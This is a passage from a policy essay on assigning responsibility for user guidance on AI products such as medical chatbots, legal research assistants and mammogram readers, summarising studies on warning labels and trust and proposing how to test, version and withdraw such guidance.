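| Error rates on the most dangerous questions | Vendor | Outside tester that regrades a sample | Vendor for its own tests, a levy on vendors for the regrading | Vendor, on the day it replaces the model |
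| When to get help whatever the chatbot answers | Panel of emergency doctors, patients and statisticians | Public health agency | Public money | Panel's editor |
| Where the advice appears in the product | Vendor | The same agency, after a test on users | Vendor | Vendor's product manager |

The vendor shouldn't control the medical warnings because it can gain users by removing them. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping disclaimers may help companies win more trust as they compete for users. This is an interpretation of their motives, but the incentive is real. Doctors shouldn't write the advice alone either, since they risk little by being too cautious.

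For the woman with chest pain, the panel could write: "If ChatGPT tells you to get emergency care, go. If it tells you that new chest pain can wait, call 911 anyway." This is more useful than telling her to ignore chatbots, because ChatGPT might catch an emergency that she missed.

A panel that meets a few times a year can't keep up with a product that changes every few months, but the vendor can publish each new model's error rates on the day of its release. The advice on chest pain doesn't depend on the model, so the panel has to reconsider it only if new evidence would change it.

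A harder problem is that no law makes OpenAI take part. If it refuses, the panel can publish its own advice and state that OpenAI has supplied no error rates for chest pain. Users would know less than they should but would have an answer to the most urgent question.

### A legal research assistant in a law firm

A lawyer can open a cited case and read it, so she depends much less on an outside approver than a patient does. The firm's main job is to decide which answers its lawyers must check.

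| Part | Writer | Approver | Payer | Updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by type of question, and how recent the database is | Vendor | Firm's research librarian, who tests a sample | Vendor for its tests, firm for the sample | Vendor's account manager, as the contract requires |
| Which answers to check, and how | Research librarian and a lawyer from each department | Firm's general counsel | Firm | Head of research |
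| Minimum duties to clients and courts | Bar association | State courts, for the binding rules | Bar members | Bar's ethics committee |

The librarian could take 150 research questions from closed cases, remove the clients' details and ask the tool to answer them. If the tool got 6 of 100 questions on the firm's home state wrong, its true error rate there would probably be between 3 and 12 percent. If it got 12 of 50 questions on other states wrong, the rate would probably be between 14 and 37 percent. Even these rough figures would support different rules for the two kinds of question.

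The firm might then tell its lawyers: "Open every source cited in a court filing. For an internal memo on our state's law, open the sources your conclusion depends on. For other states, use the tool only to find leads." The vendor couldn't have written these rules because it doesn't know which memos matter to the firm.

If an invented case reaches a judge, the firm might blame the vendor's error rate, and the vendor might blame the firm's checking rule. The lawyer who signed the filing is still responsible to the court. *A buyer's guide to AI in health and care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020) advises British health organizations to agree on who is responsible for failures before they sign a contract. A law firm's contract can likewise make the vendor responsible for the accuracy of its figures and the firm responsible for its checking rule.

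### Whom readers believe

Even correct guidance is useless if nobody believes it. Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), commissioned by the British government, drew on online focus groups with 35 people, who each attended two. The participants wanted an independent body with technical expertise to check AI products, and did not trust developers to do it alone, because developers want to make money. For health products, they preferred well-known bodies such as the National Health Service or the British Medical Association.

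Most participants said it would be enough to know that a product was certified. They liked the word "validation", partly because the explanation they read mentioned an independent check, while "formal verification" sounded like jargon. But some said that for driverless cars, no certificate would persuade them until they had seen other people use the cars safely.

These are the views of 35 people about certificates they never had to rely on. Thinks Insight and Strategy concluded that communication should focus on who did the checking rather than what they checked. That may well raise trust, but it won't help people trust good products more than bad ones unless the checker refuses to certify the bad ones.

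Experiments have found weaker effects. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither statement had much effect on how far people said they trusted the adviser. But they seemed to entrust more money to the one with the proof (a median of €65,000 compared with €50,000), so what people say about trust may not match what they do.

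The participants' trust changed much more when they learned whether their investment had succeeded. That is understandable but unwise, because one good investment is weak evidence that an adviser is good.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels raised trust in AI and another that found no evidence that they did. The results may differ because labels work best on products that people already find moderately trustworthy.

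Word choice can also change impressions without changing decisions. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but didn't significantly change how people judged particular driving scenarios. Guidance can leave the word out, since it makes software seem kinder.

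An independent approver's name should therefore appear on the text, next to a statement of what the approver checked. "The health agency checked these error rates for version 4" gives readers a reason to believe the rates without suggesting that the agency approved every answer.

### Less trust isn't always better calibrated

Warnings often fail to change decisions. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to diagnose three invented patients, then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnoses. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and 15.3 percent of the time without it.

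The estimate is imprecise. The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so the notice had little trust to reduce. The researchers deliberately made each case ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether the students changed their minds at the right times.

A more specific warning can lower trust without preventing the harm. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, after instructing the chatbot to take the person's side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it. The warning did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends. It may have had a small effect on how right people felt, but the results rule out a large one.

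General training may not protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free answers. Part of that gap may be due to the error-free answers raising the second group's scores.

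Warnings can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from an AI model and answered again. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the direct answer. All three tended to reduce reliance on bad advice, but also on useful advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic task, which had two questions.

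Guidance seems more promising when it helps people see which answers or tasks are risky. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. So if a product provides sources, telling people to open them is better than telling them to be careful.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested guidance written without the vendor. They worked with six members of the public on a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. They then randomly assigned 592 Australian adults without a university education to see the animation, the images or neither, and had them rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions.

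| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Higher-risk questions, such as whether symptoms need a doctor | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Trust fell overall, but people became more cautious only about the higher-risk questions. This is much closer to calibrated trust than a general drop would be. However, the researchers measured only intentions, and they didn't ask what people would do instead of asking ChatGPT. Someone who stops asking it about chest pain may be no safer if they go to bed instead of calling a doctor. The researchers had drafted their messages by May 2024, so an agency that wanted to use them today would first have to check which questions are still risky.

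### How to test the wording

A test of guidance should measure what readers decide, not whether they like the text or find it clear. A simple test takes six steps.

1. Recruit people like the product's real users. A test on medical students won't show how well a text works for frightened patients.
2. Collect real answers from the current version of the product, and have experts mark them right or wrong.
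3. Assign each reader at random to one of the texts, or to no text.
4. Ask readers what they would do before they see the product's answer, then show it and ask again. Bo and colleagues used this design because it shows how the advice changed each decision.
5. Pay a small bonus for correct decisions, so that readers have a reason to think.
6. Count separately how often readers rely on right answers and on wrong ones.

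The last step matters because a single score can hide the effect of a blanket warning. These invented results come from a test in which half of the product's answers were wrong:

| Text | Relied on right answers | Relied on wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| "Can make mistakes. Check important information." | 50% | 20% | 65% |
| Names the tasks that often go wrong | 80% | 20% | 80% |

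A vendor could truthfully report that its blanket warning cut reliance on wrong answers by two thirds. But readers also rejected many more right answers and made no more correct decisions than people with no guidance.

The balance changes if the product is usually right. If 95 percent of its answers were correct, readers with no guidance would decide correctly most often, 87.5 percent of the time compared with 80 percent for readers of the specific text, but they would also act on three times as many wrong answers. No guidance might then be better for questions about opening hours, but the specific text would almost certainly be better for drug doses. A tester should therefore weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does.

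Chance can make one text look better than another. Suppose 62 percent of 200 readers choose correctly with the old text, and 74 percent of another 200 do so with a new one. The gain is 12 percentage points, and its 95 percent interval is

12 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 12 ± 9 points,

or about 3 to 21 points. The new text is probably better, but the improvement could be small. If it costs no more to publish, that is enough reason to use it. If it would add a minute to every nurse's work, a larger test would be sensible first. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 5 points, the tester would need about 1,400 readers for each text.

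### Tie every text to a version

A tested text can become wrong as soon as the vendor updates the product, even if the update is an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the mammogram reader Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version.

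But 11 of those 737 cancers had the highest score in the old version and lost it in the new one. Among 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it. The new version also gave that score to 31.4 percent of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2 percent. A radiologist still following guidance for the old version could misjudge what a high or low score meant.

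Each text should therefore state which product, version and settings it covers, when someone last tested it, when it expires and who is responsible for it. A hospital's text might begin, "This text covers version 2.1 on our Siemens machines. We last tested it in November 2026. It expires in November 2027, or earlier if we change the software, threshold or machine. The lead breast radiologist is responsible for it."

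The expiry date should depend on how fast the product changes. A year may be reasonable for a tool that can't change without the hospital's consent, but three months would be safer for a chatbot's error rates. When a text expires, a stricter default should replace it, such as "check every answer on this subject". Deleting the text without a replacement could lead users to think the risk had gone.

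Some events should force a review before the expiry date:

- The vendor releases a new version or changes the product's settings.
- The deployer changes its equipment, procedures or mix of patients.
- A number that the deployer monitors leaves its normal range.
- Someone suffers serious harm, or narrowly escapes it, after relying on the product.
- An outside test contradicts the text.
- The vendor changes what it advertises the product for, or people start using it for a new task.

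The guidance should give the normal range as a number. If a tool usually flags 10 percent of mammograms and a hospital takes 500 a week, chance alone would rarely move the weekly rate outside about 6 to 14 percent. The London trial found that the women who came for screening differed greatly from week to week, so a hospital should investigate a single odd week before changing the threshold. Joshi and Cushnan advise buyers to ask vendors before purchase how they will handle performance that drifts outside an acceptable margin.

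Withdrawing guidance should be easier than restoring it. The lead radiologist should be able to suspend the hospital's guidance the same day, without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee, but only the approver should be able to restore it. Drug manufacturers follow a similar rule when they strengthen or soften a warning. At a law firm, the head of research can have the power to suspend the guidance. For a general chatbot, the outside tester should be able to publicly withdraw its approval of the error rates, and the panel should be able to change its own advice without the vendor's consent.

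### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Outdated text is the easiest failure to find. The editor can compare the product version named in the guidance with the one on the screen, and check whether the person named as responsible still works at the organization. Guidance that hasn't changed through several product updates may still be right, but someone should be able to show the test that confirmed it.

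Contradictions are harder to notice because each text may look sensible alone. Every few months, the editor should collect everything a user can see, including the advertising, the contract, the notice in the product and the deployer's own rules, and look in each for the answer to the same practical question. For the mammogram tool, the question could be "Can a radiologist skip the second look when the score is low?" If the manual allows this and the hospital's rule forbids it, the radiologist has to guess which to follow.

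The parts of the guidance that nobody owns tend to be where one author's job ends and another's begins. For example, the vendor and the hospital may each assume that the other checks the threshold after an update. To find such gaps, the editor can pick a few sentences and ask who would have to correct each one if it turned out to be wrong. If the answer is "the committee" or "probably the vendor", nobody owns that sentence yet.
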